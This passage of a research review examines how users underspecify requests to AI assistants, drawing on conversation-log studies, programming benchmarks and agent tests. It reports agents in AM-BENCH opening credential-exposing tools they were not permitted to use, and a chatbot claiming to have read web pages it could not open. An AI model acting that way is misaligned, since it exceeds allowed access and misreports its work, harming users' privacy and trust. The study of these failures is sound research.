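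Many of these users may have had no key constraints to mention, so this result doesn't show that most users leave them out. Shao and colleagues report that 34 percent of conversations contained no actionable task, a category that includes casual chat and plain questions, and the model rated those too. Someone who asks what causes hiccups would presumably get a low score without having left anything out.

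The model also rated how far users broke their work into steps. In 41 percent of conversations, it gave the lowest score, which meant the user asked for the whole result at once. This is different from leaving out information, because a person can ask for an entire complaint letter at once and still supply the dates, the order number and the refund they want.

People do seem to say more when more depends on the answer. The average specificity score was 1.21 times as high for high-stakes tasks, such as contracts and regulatory filings, as for trivial private ones. The increase is modest. If trivial tasks scored 2.74, the overall average, high-stakes tasks would score about 3.3, which is still short of the 4 that stands for having mentioned the key constraints. (Since the scale starts at 1, "1.21 times" does not mean 21 percent more detail.)

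Some of the increase may come from conversation length and the way stakes were rated, rather than from more careful requests. High-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long, averaging 12.4 turns against 6.5, and the model rated all of the user's messages together, so these users had more chances to add details. The model also judged the stakes from the same text, so added details could themselves raise the stakes rating. For example, an email to a client looks more consequential if the user has mentioned that the contract is at risk.

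### When the gap causes trouble

Specificity scores describe how people write. Shao and colleagues also measured friction, meaning any event in a conversation that slows the user's progress towards their goal. They found friction in 49.7 percent of conversations and used the model to identify its main source in each of those.

| Main source of friction | Share of conversations with friction | Share of all conversations |
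|---|---|---|
| The user's underspecification alone | 18.8% | 9.3% |
| The user's underspecification, compounded by the model's misreading | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| The model alone, mostly through limited abilities or invented facts | 38.6% | 19.2% |
| A user with adversarial intent | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Adding the two rows that involve underspecification gives

0.497 × (0.188 + 0.420) ≈ 0.30

In about 30 percent of all conversations, something the user left out contributed to a visible problem. This is probably the most useful estimate available, because it covers ordinary use and counts only gaps that had an effect. A vague request that got a good answer shouldn't have counted. The paper's definition of friction lists underspecification as an example, which could make the result circular, but the model was asked whether the conversation contained a misunderstanding, an incorrect output, an unmet expectation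 or something similar.

The 21 percent for compounded problems is less reliable than the 9 percent for underspecification alone. The model's instructions for naming the source of a problem gave "underspecified prompt" as the first example of a user-side cause and "User underspecification" as the first example of a label, which may have made it more likely to choose that explanation. The instructions also let it attribute a problem to both sides. A model can easily do that after reading a long, muddled exchange, even though some of these users may have been clear.

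Other errors would make the 30 percent figure too low. The model named only the main source of friction, so it would not count an omission that played a minor part in a conversation where Claude also invented a fact. It could also detect only friction that showed in the text. If Claude guessed a budget wrongly and the user bought the laptop anyway, the conversation would look like a success. However, friction doesn't always mean failure, since users often sort the problem out.

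### What users do make clear

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) counts good habits rather than omissions. It covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 (a footnote gives the year as 2025). Anthropic kept only conversations with several exchanges and removed greetings, one-word messages, tests and chitchat. Claude Sonnet 4 then checked each one for eleven behaviors. Users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only 30 percent of conversations, for instance by asking it to push back on weak assumptions. According to Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*, they clarified their goal in about half and gave examples of a good result in about 41 percent.

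The other half of these conversations may still have had a clear goal. A request like "Translate this into Polish" already contains its goal. Instructions about how to interact are even less necessary, and most good answers don't depend on them.

Anthropic excluded conversations that ended after one exchange, which are the majority in WildChat, and this probably makes users look more forthcoming than they are. In the sample, people clarified their goal 23.6 percentage points more often in conversations where they refined Claude's first answer. Those conversations made up 86 percent of the sample, so the rates must be roughly 53 percent with refinement and 30 percent without it. If people in one-exchange conversations clarify their goal about as often as those who didn't refine anything, the share of all conversations in which people do so would be well below half.

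One of the eleven behaviors, identifying missing context, comes closer to measuring omissions. Anthropic treats it as a way of evaluating Claude's output and reports that it was four times as common in conversations with refinement as in those without, a difference of 17.1 percentage points. These figures imply that users noticed something missing and said so in about 23 percent of conversations with refinement and 6 percent of those without, or roughly 20 percent of these longer conversations overall. That fits reasonably well with the 30 percent in Shao and colleagues' study, where the user did not have to notice the cause.

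All these behaviors were about equally common in the six languages Anthropic compared, mostly within three percentage points. This is somewhat reassuring about the many English-only studies, although everyone in this sample had chosen to use Claude and was willing to continue past the first answer.

### When the full request is known

A controlled study can measure omissions without a judge having to guess what the user needed. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* cites one in which hired annotators received a fully specified instruction and had to reproduce it in their own words through a chat window. They left something out 66 percent of the time, although they had the whole text and can't have been unsure of the goal.

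These people had no personal need for the answer, which may have made them careless. Some may also have left out details that they correctly saw the chatbot didn't need. The 66 percent therefore measures how often people shorten, and is an upper limit on how often they leave out something that matters. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used a similar design on a larger scale, collecting 7,336 conversations in which people worked on exam questions with a chatbot. How well the chatbot did alone on a question did not predict how well people did with its help. This would happen if people often failed to pass on the whole question, but it could have other causes, such as people misreading a correct answer.

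### Which figure answers which question

Suppose someone types "write an email to my landlord". The chatbot drafts a polite request for repairs, and the user replies that they want to end the lease in March and need the deposit back. A study of first messages would count this request as underspecified, and Shao and colleagues' friction measure would probably record a misunderstanding. But their specificity rating covers the whole conversation, so the user might get a 4 for the details in the second message. The AI Fluency Index would credit the user with clarifying the goal.

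| Source | Requests | What counted | Judge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaviya and colleagues | 3,580 test prompts, published by 2024 | Essential information missing | GPT-4o | 18% |
| Malaviya and colleagues | The same prompts | More context needed | Three models, all agreeing | 53% |
| Herlihy and colleagues | 600 OpenAssistant requests, published in 2023 | Hard to answer well without the missing factor | GPT-4 | 24% |
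| Herlihy and colleagues | The same requests | Any gap, including minor ones | GPT-4 | 82% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | 500 short WildChat questions, 2023–24 | No concrete answer without guessing | GPT-4o | Over 75% |
| *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* | 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant, undated | "Critical information" missing | Not explained | Over 50% |
| Shao and colleagues | 249,834 Claude conversations, April–May 2026 | User's wording scored 3 or lower out of 6 | A Claude model | At least 56% |
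| Shao and colleagues | The same conversations | Underspecification contributed to friction | A Claude model | About 30% |
| Anthropic | 9,830 longer Claude conversations, January 2026 | User identified missing context | Claude Sonnet 4 | About 20% |
| *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, citing another study | Complete instructions given to hired annotators | Any part of the instruction left out | Comparison with the original | 66% |

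Based on the evidence, more detail would improve the answers to between about half and about four fifths of requests. Estimates near four fifths come from counting minor gaps or from looking only at very short questions.

The two studies that explain their method found that 18 to 24 percent of requests lack something the assistant needs to answer well. Both used older collections, with many prompts from people who were testing models or helping to train one. Herlihy and colleagues expect novices to leave out more, and if they are right, the share among ordinary users is higher. It could even be "over half", as *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* reports, but that paper gives no criterion for its figure, so we can't tell.

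Users' omissions visibly cause trouble in between 9 and 30 percent of all Claude conversations. The higher figure includes cases where the model's misreading also played a part. A third of conversations involve no task, and if none of the trouble occurred in those, the share among conversations with a task could be as high as 46 percent.

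## What do people leave out?

People can leave out a request's purpose or audience, a fact about their situation, a hard constraint, a preference, the form the answer should take, or the standard it has to meet. They can also leave out the contents of a file, web page or earlier chat that they wrongly think the assistant can see. Researchers have counted some of these mistaken assumptions in real conversations. For the other kinds of omission, the evidence is mostly examples, controlled tests and studies of what people do include.

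### What people put in a message

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Show or Tell?*, divided 211,414 requests from WildChat into their parts. They began with 317,373 opening messages and removed spam and anything that wasn't a request, such as plain factual questions. A language model assigned every word of the remaining messages to one of four parts:

- the request itself, meaning the task or goal
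- context, meaning supporting information, including any text the user wants the model to work on
- a role for the model to play, such as a multilingual expert
- expressions, meaning the leftover general-purpose wording, such as "Hi, can you help me to"

In one example, someone pastes a research paper between two instructions, "2 page summary" and "no extra words just show the paragraphs". The paper is context, both instructions are part of the request, and the prompt includes no role or greeting. The user specifies the length and format but not who will read the summary or why.

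The labels describe what people wrote, so they can't directly show what is missing. "Write a haiku about rain" has no context but needs none, while a message with ten pasted pages may still not state its purpose. The context label also covers very different things, such as a pasted tenancy contract and a user's explanation that their landlord is also their uncle.

For comparison, the researchers divided up requests that Wikipedia editors made to each other and that people posted on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Chatbot users spent a smaller share of their words on expressions and varied them less. Bare commands such as "Write an article about jogging" explain part of this, but the difference remained among messages with conversational features such as "you", "I" or a greeting. Pasted text may explain some of the smaller share, since a long article shrinks the share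 of everything around it, but it wouldn't explain the lower variety. People seem to drop much of the social wording when they write to a chatbot. This leaves out little that the assistant needs, because phrases such as "sorry to bother you" don't state requirements such as a budget.

### Purpose, circumstances, constraints and preferences

One test request in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* is "Palo Alto Japanese food". It is a shortened version of a complete request, so it is realistic but not a real user's message. It leaves out that the imagined user wants a recommendation for a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, at about $120 a person, ideally with a private room.

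The business dinner is a fact about the user's situation, and the $120 is a constraint. The private room is harder to classify. The simulated user's instructions list it as "required", but the reply they specify is "private room preferred". If the room is required, the assistant should discard every restaurant without one, but if it is only preferred, a very good restaurant without one could still come first. Real users probably blur requirements and preferences too. "Somewhere cheap" can mean a firm limit of $20 or a mild wish not to overspend.

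The 4,930 complete requests behind this test averaged 1.36 goals and 4.63 details each. They were unusually thorough, but they give some idea of how much a four-word message can leave out.

Purpose is different from the other omissions because it often determines which of them matter. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of someone who asks for an image of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the image is for a furniture catalogue, the wood probably matters more. The researchers score the final description of an image by how much of what the user wanted it contains:

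score = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *χ*<sub>i</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>

Here *w*<sub>i</sub> is the importance of detail *i*, from 0 to 1, and *χ*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the description includes that detail and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that for the catalogue, the table has a weight of 0.9 and the food 0.1. A description that covers only the food scores 0.1. For a cookery magazine the weights might be the other way round, and the same description would score 0.9.

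When M R and colleagues gave every detail equal weight instead, their results hardly changed. But they had taken the details from long descriptions of photographs, which don't include the reason someone wants the picture, so the results don't show how much purpose matters when a real person has one. Taylor thought that purpose was probably what mattered most at the library desk.

Some users do explain their circumstances. In *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) analysed 1,193 chatbot conversations. They list sharing one's background and situation among the strategies people use to manage a conversation. The facts needed vary with the request. The right recipe may depend on an allergy, the answer to a tax question on the user's country, and the answer to a health question on a symptom the user didn't think to mention.

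### What image prompts make visible

A written answer can avoid details that the user didn't give, but a picture of a wedding cake has to show a cake of some colour. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses the term "attribute hallucination" for properties that an image model adds when the prompt doesn't imply them. For example, "a doctor" may keep producing a man in a white coat, "a wedding cake" a tall white one with tiers, and "a child" a smiling, well-dressed one outdoors. The paper gives no frequencies for these examples, but they show what short image prompts tend to leave open, including gender, colour, style and mood, some of which the user may not care about.

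General knowledge is little help in guessing many visual details. M R and colleagues removed up to 15 details from each photograph description and had a small language model reconstruct the description from a short request. Without asking questions, the model recovered about 15 percent of the missing details. The model that guessed well in Huang and colleagues' medical cases could use listed answers and medical regularities, but a model can't infer that there is a cat on the left from knowing that a photograph shows a garden.

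*Position* (2026), an essay arguing that natural language shouldn't fully replace formal languages, describes how image prompts grow over repeated attempts. A user might start with "a cat" and work up to "a fluffy orange tabby cat, sitting, front view, studio lighting, photorealistic". Some of the added details may be preferences the user formed along the way, rather than ones they left out of the first prompt. For example, the user may have decided on an orange cat only after seeing a grey one.

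Longer prompts also contain words that aren't ordinary descriptions of what the user wants. People add "4k" or "trending" because these words tend to improve the picture, regardless of what they normally mean. They also add "no extra fingers", which a human illustrator wouldn't need to be told. That instruction is needed only because of a particular model's weaknesses, so a user can't be expected to include it the first time.

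### The form of the answer and the standard it has to meet

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, one complete request is "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications", much of which is about the form of the answer. The shortest version, "Help me work on this article", leaves out the kind of task, the format and the focus.

People who ask a chatbot to change a program sometimes don't say whether they want the whole program back or only the altered lines. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2026), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied conversations about Python from WildChat, an anonymous log of chatbot conversations. When users asked for a change to a long program, the chatbot often returned only the altered lines, and some users then had to ask for the "full code". Nobody knows how experienced these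 users were, but WildChat's creators think most of its users are probably connected with the IT community.

People also ask for a judgment without giving a standard. One user wrote "Review this an tell me what's missing", followed by a block of code. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't tell what the user wanted checked. The program might have needed to run without errors, run faster or meet the terms of a school assignment, and each would call for a different review. "Is this cover letter any good?" has the same problem if the assistant doesn't know what job the letter is for. Users can convey a standard by giving an example of a good result.

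### Links, files and earlier chats

O'Brien and colleagues mainly wanted to find users who expected the chatbot to do something it couldn't. This version of WildChat's chatbot exchanged only text and couldn't open web pages, receive files, run programs or remember earlier conversations. Language models screened 11,429 English conversations about Python and flagged likely cases, which the researchers then read. After they removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 contained at least one request for something the chatbot couldn't do.

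| What the user seemed to expect the chatbot to do | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Open a link or use live web content | 221 |
| Calculate like a calculator | 85 |
| Run a program | 84 |
| Produce a picture, plot or sound | 62 |
| Remember a separate conversation | 8 |
| Use the user's own computer | 7 |
| Know about developments after its training | 6 |
| Clear the conversation on command | 5 |

(A few conversations are in more than one row.)

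A request like "1+1" is fully specified, even if the user is wrong to think of the chatbot as a calculator. But a user who sends a link the chatbot can't open has left out the contents of the page while believing they supplied them. One person gave a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to read it. The chatbot wrote a program that used guessed column names, Month, Day and Hour. When the program failed, the chatbot's reply included advice to check that those columns existed. The user had little reason to suspect that the column names were missing from the request.

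Users who refer to an earlier chat can leave out even more, including what they were trying to do in it. One user began, "i have code that you and i were working on earlier", and pasted in the script. The chatbot described the code in general terms, and the user then had to explain that they were working with someone else's program and that the chatbot had been suggesting corrections.

The 450 conversations are about 4 percent of those screened. This is a minimum, because the models could have missed cases and the researchers looked only for misconceptions that leave clear traces. In an earlier random sample of 500 conversations, the researchers found signs of a misconception in 50, but they used a broader list that included some types they later found too ambiguous. The logs can't show what people believed. Some may have been testing the chatbot, and others may have pasted in a whole homework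 assignment without checking whether a chatbot could do every part of it.

The chatbot often failed to correct the mistake. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" found an explicit refusal in 63 percent of conversations where the user wanted a picture or other non-text output, but in only 25 percent of those involving links or web content. In some of the other web conversations, the chatbot claimed to have read the page. Among IP addresses where someone made the web-access mistake, 18 percent had it in more than one conversation, while none had repeated requests for a picture. This may be because users can easily see that a picture is missing but may not notice that a summary is invented. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who got a clear refusal may also have stopped using the chatbot.

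Many current assistants can search the web, open files and draw on earlier chats, so these counts don't apply to them. Users now have to know what an assistant can do with its current settings. O'Brien and colleagues note that these abilities can vary with the product, the date and the subscription, even when the chat window looks much the same.

### Too little information, or the wrong words?

A chatbot may misunderstand a beginner because the beginner used the wrong words or because they left out information. Two studies of novice programmers separate these causes. The participants had completed one programming course, so they aren't quite lay users, but their tasks had known correct answers.

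*StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,749 prompts from 80 students working on 48 small programming problems. For each problem, a student saw a function's name and a few examples of its input and correct output, then described in English what the function should do. A model wrote the function from that description, and the system tested it. Students could revise and try again. Of the 637 first attempts, 187 (29 percent) succeeded. Successful and failed first descriptions had the same average length, 28.8 words, so the successful students weren't simply writing more.

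In one problem, students had to describe how to calculate a shopping bill with tax. One student correctly explained how to multiply each price by its quantity, add the results and apply the tax. For the first example, this gives 15.4401, but the expected answer was 15.44, so the program failed until the student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places. The student had left out the rounding even though the expected answers on the screen showed it.

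Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, used these prompts to test the two explanations separately. To test wording, they replaced terms for 12 programming concepts with alternatives that students use, such as "whole number" for "integer", and changed nothing else in the prompt. They then had two newer models write 200 programs from each version and compared how many worked. Correcting non-standard terms rarely helped. Some substitutions did harm, especially those that changed the meaning. For example, a "set" is a different type of data from a "list", and printing a value is different from returning it.

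To test the effect of missing information, experienced teachers listed the facts, or "clues", that a description of each problem needed, usually three to six. They then marked which clues appeared in 303 sequences of students' attempts. A student's last prompt succeeded 86 percent of the time when it contained every clue, and 40 percent of the time when at least one was missing.

Unlike the wording test, which was an experiment, the clue test shows only a correlation. Students who understood a problem better may have included more clues and also made fewer other mistakes. The researchers also chose the clues partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, so some of the correlation comes from how they chose them. Their statement that prompts with missing clues "almost always fail" is too strong, since 40 percent succeeded, though in some of those cases the function's name supplied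 the missing fact. The results still suggest that missing information was a bigger problem for these students than the wrong vocabulary.

Some gaps are hard for a human reader to see. One student in Babe and colleagues' study described how to capitalise every other letter in a word, with separate rules for words of odd and even length. The description looks clear, but when the researchers repeatedly generated programs from it, they got at least seven that behaved differently from each other. The student didn't say, for instance, whether the other letters should become lowercase. The student had no reason to look for a gap, because their first attempt had passed.

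### Writing more for the AI than for a colleague

People sometimes write more for an AI than they would for a person. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at their own institution to plan a project lasting several months and write two briefs for it, one for a new human colleague and one for an AI. Participants had 20 minutes for each brief. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175.

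Every participant gave the AI more prescriptive instructions about what to produce than they would give a person. Eight told it which sources to use, and several told it when to stop and check with them. One participant, who was planning a home renovation in San Francisco, told it to use the city's building and planning departments and social media posts by people with first-hand experience. He said he would keep only the first two paragraphs of the brief for a human, because he wouldn't hire someone who didn't know to go to the planning department.

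Briefs for a human colleague put more emphasis on purpose than briefs for the AI. Participants explained why the project was exciting, asked open questions and left the colleague room to choose a method, partly because they thought a person would need motivating and could work out the steps from the goal. They expected the AI to follow instructions literally and carry on in the wrong direction.

This fits with what Zhu and colleagues found in WildChat, since people can use less social wording with an AI and still give it more instructions. But the participants in the briefing study were early adopters of AI who had used tools that work unsupervised for long periods. Writing the two versions one after the other may also have encouraged them to exaggerate the difference. Someone typing a quick question on their phone doesn't have 20 minutes to spend or a project of several months to protect.

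The longer briefs may still have left things out. The participants felt that their briefs were complete, but no AI carried them out, so this wasn't tested. A longer brief also can't include decisions its writer hasn't made, and one participant remarked that people often start a project without a clear picture of what they want.

### Which omissions recur, and which depend on the task

People can leave the purpose, format or standard of success out of almost any kind of request. The breakfast picture lacks a purpose, the article lacks a format, and the code review lacks a standard. An assistant can check for all three without knowing much about the subject, although many simple requests need none of them.

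The facts, constraints and preferences an assistant needs depend on the task. It may need a budget to recommend a restaurant, allergies to suggest a recipe, column names to write a data program, or a rounding rule to calculate a shopping bill. Detecting that one of these is missing requires knowledge of what usually changes the answer in that field. Some of them also depend on the individual; for example, a private room can be essential for one business dinner and irrelevant to another.

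A request that relies on a link, file or earlier chat leaves a gap if the assistant can't access that material. "Summarise this page", sent with a link, provides everything necessary if the assistant can open the page, but almost nothing otherwise.

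## What goes wrong when the assistant guesses?

An assistant that lacks a detail usually guesses it, and the guess is often good. The most detailed measurement of this comes from prompts that developers write once for software products many customers rely on, so it isn't direct evidence about lay users.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, studied three AI products that explain computer code, give travel advice and write product descriptions, respectively. For each product, they drew up 20 requirements that human annotators considered important, such as opening with a summary or warning travellers about the weather. Each test prompt stated only ten of them. The researchers checked how often three models met each requirement. In 41.1 percent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time.

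That is a strict standard, since a requirement that a model met in nine answers out of ten doesn't count towards the 41.1 percent. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 points on average. Models guessed best on format, where they reached the 98 percent standard in 70.7 percent of cases. For requirements that apply only in some situations, such as the weather warning, they reached it in 22.9 percent. An assistant writing a letter is much more likely to guess that it needs a greeting than that the person receiving it has just lost their husband.

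### Guesses that change from one version to the next

The models also met unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones. When Yang and colleagues varied which other requirements a prompt stated, a model's success rate varied more than twice as much for an unstated requirement as for a stated one. When they replaced one version of a model with another, the success rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. For example, answers from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48 percent less likely to be easy to skim than answers from the May version.

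This matters most to a developer whose prompt has to keep working for every customer. Yang and colleagues consider it less of a problem for people who chat with an assistant directly, because those people usually need a good answer only once. It could still affect someone who asks for a meal plan with the same short prompt each week and one day gets a different kind of plan.

Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem either. Models met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When a prompt stated 19 at once, the average fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some of the requirements conflicted with each other, but models also dropped others for no obvious reason. These models are from 2024, and newer ones can probably follow longer lists. Few requests from ordinary users contain anywhere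 near 19 requirements. GPT-4o's drop of about 14 points was also smaller than the average drop from leaving a requirement out. The two figures cover different sets of models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that stating a requirement usually worked better than leaving it out.

### Details that arrive late

A user who sees a wrong guess can supply the missing detail in the next message. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* tests how well models use details that arrive this way. Philippe Laban and three colleagues created artificial gaps by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including programming, maths and summarising.

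One of the instructions is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will take Jay to get ready for the snowball fight. If the user then adds that Jay makes 20 an hour and needs 60, the model may answer "three hours". In the next message, the user mentions the melting. Jay loses eight snowballs an hour, so he gains only 12 and the correct answer is five hours.

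In tasks like this one, the model could answer after every message, and the conversation ended in success as soon as any answer was right. The model therefore wasn't penalized for the wrong answer "three hours" itself, and the task tested whether it could then reach the correct answer, five.

Across 15 models, scores were on average 39 percent lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when it was given complete. Splitting the instructions had also changed their wording, so the researchers gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list. The models then kept 95.1 percent of their original performance, so the new wording explains little of the drop. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

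Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times, which let them separate two ways of doing badly:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

A model that solves a problem in seven runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, while a model that solves it every time has the same aptitude and an unreliability of zero. When the researchers split the instructions, aptitude fell by 16 percent and unreliability rose by 112 percent. The models could still do most of the tasks on a good run, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task averaged about 50 points. To users this would look like luck, since two people could add the same details and only one would get a usable answer.

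The researchers trace the problem mainly to early guesses. Models offered a full solution before they had the facts, then built later answers on it. They also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between, and wrote long replies that made their own assumptions hard to tell apart from what the user had said. A comparison on four of the tasks supports this explanation. GPT-4o averaged 93.0 with complete instructions and 59.1 when they were split across messages. When the simulated user repeated everything in a final message, the score rose only to 76.6. GPT-4o then had all the facts in one place, but its earlier attempts were still in the conversation.

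Training can recover much of the lost performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised the score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 44.7 to 71.7 percent on instructions split across messages, partly by teaching it to hold off answering during the earlier messages.

### Do newer models still get lost?

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python programming tasks.

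A newer test produced more favourable results. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had a simulated user add details in two later messages, with openings such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". GPT-5.5's score fell from 99 to 96 percent on maths problems, from 80 to 76 percent on database queries, from 86 to 80 percent on software repairs and from 65 to 46 percent on search tasks.

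The test sets are small, and the fall on software repairs amounts to three tasks out of 50. The search result is also odd, because GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 57 percent, when the user changed some details and switched tasks as well as adding information. The results don't contradict the 33 percent, because two late additions are easier to handle than a whole instruction given in fragments. They suggest that by mid-2026 a leading model could take in a couple of forgotten details in most well-defined tasks with little loss. Switching to a related task partway through had a larger effect, lowering GPT-5.5's maths score to 87.5 percent. When the user added information, changed details and switched tasks twice each, the score was 80.5 percent.

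It's unclear how any of this applies to real conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, defend the early guess as a sensible default, because training rewards models for being helpful and a guess that suits the average user is often helpful. They object that the simulated users in Laban's test never correct a wrong guess. The user just supplies the next piece, and the model treats this as agreement. A real person who read "three hours" might reply that it can't be right. But Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, because their simulated user eventually supplies every fact and never strays from the subject. These differences would shift the result in opposite directions, so the 39 percent isn't an estimate of how much vague requests worsen the results ordinary users get.

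Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger or better-trained models cannot close the gap, because the information a user leaves out isn't in the conversation. That is true of a first message, but by the end of a complete split conversation the simulated user has supplied everything, so the argument doesn't explain why the final answer is still wrong. The gains from training in *Found in Conversation* are also evidence against it.

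### Questions that people really asked

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions with pictures that people had underspecified themselves. The questions came from nine Korean websites, including general question-and-answer sites and forums about games, science and programming. The people who posted them were asking other people, not an AI, and many relied on the picture to explain what they meant. One person who had taken down a hook asked how to remove the part that remained. GPT-5.1 rewrote every question to make it explicit, and human annotators checked the results. In the rewritten version, the person asks how to remove the metal fitting left on the ceiling after detaching a white hook-shaped hanger.

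| Model | Original question | Explicit question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | 43.0% |

Each score is the share of a checklist of necessary points that an answer covered, as judged by a model. Web search didn't fully make up for the missing details, because a model can search well only if it has worked out what the question is about. Search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions by 7.6 points, to about 55.6 percent, still slightly below its score on the explicit questions without search.

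Two features of the study make the gains hard to generalise. Choi and colleagues had removed the questions that three older models answered well, so the remaining ones were unusually difficult. The rewrites also described things that were already visible in the picture, such as the white hanger, which the person asking had hardly left out. In another case, someone asked whether there were more than "those 3 baby dragons", and the rewrite added the name of the game, *Genshin Impact*, which that person could easily have given, and the name of the character who sets the quest. The gain from explicit questions therefore combines the effect of adding omitted details with that of helping the model read the picture, which may partly explain why the smallest model gained most.

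Even with this help, GPT-5 recovered less than a fifth of the points it had been missing. Choi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to gaps in the models' cultural knowledge.

### When an agent acts on the guess

A wrong guess in a chat produces a poor answer, which the user can ignore. An agent may have changed files or sent something before the user sees any result. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, tested what agents do when part of their instructions is unclear. They adapted 48 computer tasks from two existing benchmarks, including scheduling meetings, finding a restaurant, summarising sales and setting permissions on a folder. Each complete request covered three kinds of information:

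- the goal, meaning the result the user wants
- the context, meaning the files, sources and other information the agent needs to produce it
- the constraints, meaning what the agent may and may not do along the way

For each kind of information, the researchers made one version of the request that left it ambiguous and one that left it out. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted these versions and the researchers reviewed them, so the omissions are again artificial. The researchers combined five models with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and ran every combination three times on every version, for 20,160 runs.

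The researchers scored each run separately for completeness and compliance. A run was complete if the agent produced the required result by the required steps, and compliant if it broke none of the constraints in the original request, including any the agent hadn't been told about. If an agent stopped to ask a question, nobody answered.

| Version of the request | Complete | Compliant | Both | Average tokens (thousands) | Agent asked a question |
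|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 | 5.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 | 4.9% |

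An unclear goal cut completion by 57.2 points, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. No agent could have avoided all of this drop. In one task, the full request asks for the number of lines in a file, while the version without a goal says little more than where the file is. The scoring still requires the line count, though a human assistant couldn't have guessed that the user wanted it either. Asking was the right response, but a run counted as incomplete if the agent stopped and waited for an answer.

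When the context was unclear, agents used 66,600 more tokens on average than with a full request, an increase of 62 percent, possibly because they were searching through sources and comparing them. Completion also fell by 51.3 points, nearly as much as with an unclear goal, so someone who pays for usage would have paid more for work that was usually unfinished.

When the constraints were unclear, completion was only 2.1 points lower than with the full request, but compliance was 73.0 points lower. When the constraint was missing, agents completed the task slightly more often than with the full request, but none of the 2,880 runs was both complete and compliant.

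Much of that fall comes from how the researchers wrote the requests. In the meeting task, the agent has to find three times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The full request forbids it to open tools that expose credentials or protected profiles, and the descriptions of those tools warn that they contain private material and aren't needed. The version with the missing constraint drops the ban and the warnings. It also tells the agent to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful", which encourages it to open the tools that the full request forbids. The ambiguous version still forbids clearly secret material but describes the same tools as part of the final submission. People who forget to mention a restriction don't normally also encourage the agent to break it, so 73.0 points probably overstates the effect of an ordinary omission.

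But the contrast between completion and compliance doesn't depend on this wording. An agent has to know the goal to produce the right result, but it can schedule a meeting without knowing which files are private.

Agents also asked the user a question far less often when a constraint was missing (4.9 percent of runs) than when a goal was missing (31.8 percent). Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if users had answered those questions and the agent had then done as well as it did with the full request. The share of runs that were both complete and compliant would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent for missing goals, but only from zero to 3.2 percent for missing constraints. Even these gains are optimistic, because the estimate doesn't account for any rule the agent broke before it asked.

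### Why unstated constraints fail silently

When a request leaves out the goal, the user usually notices, because the agent asks what to do, stops, or delivers something visibly wrong. A missing constraint is harder to notice because the user gets what they asked for and nothing about it suggests a problem.

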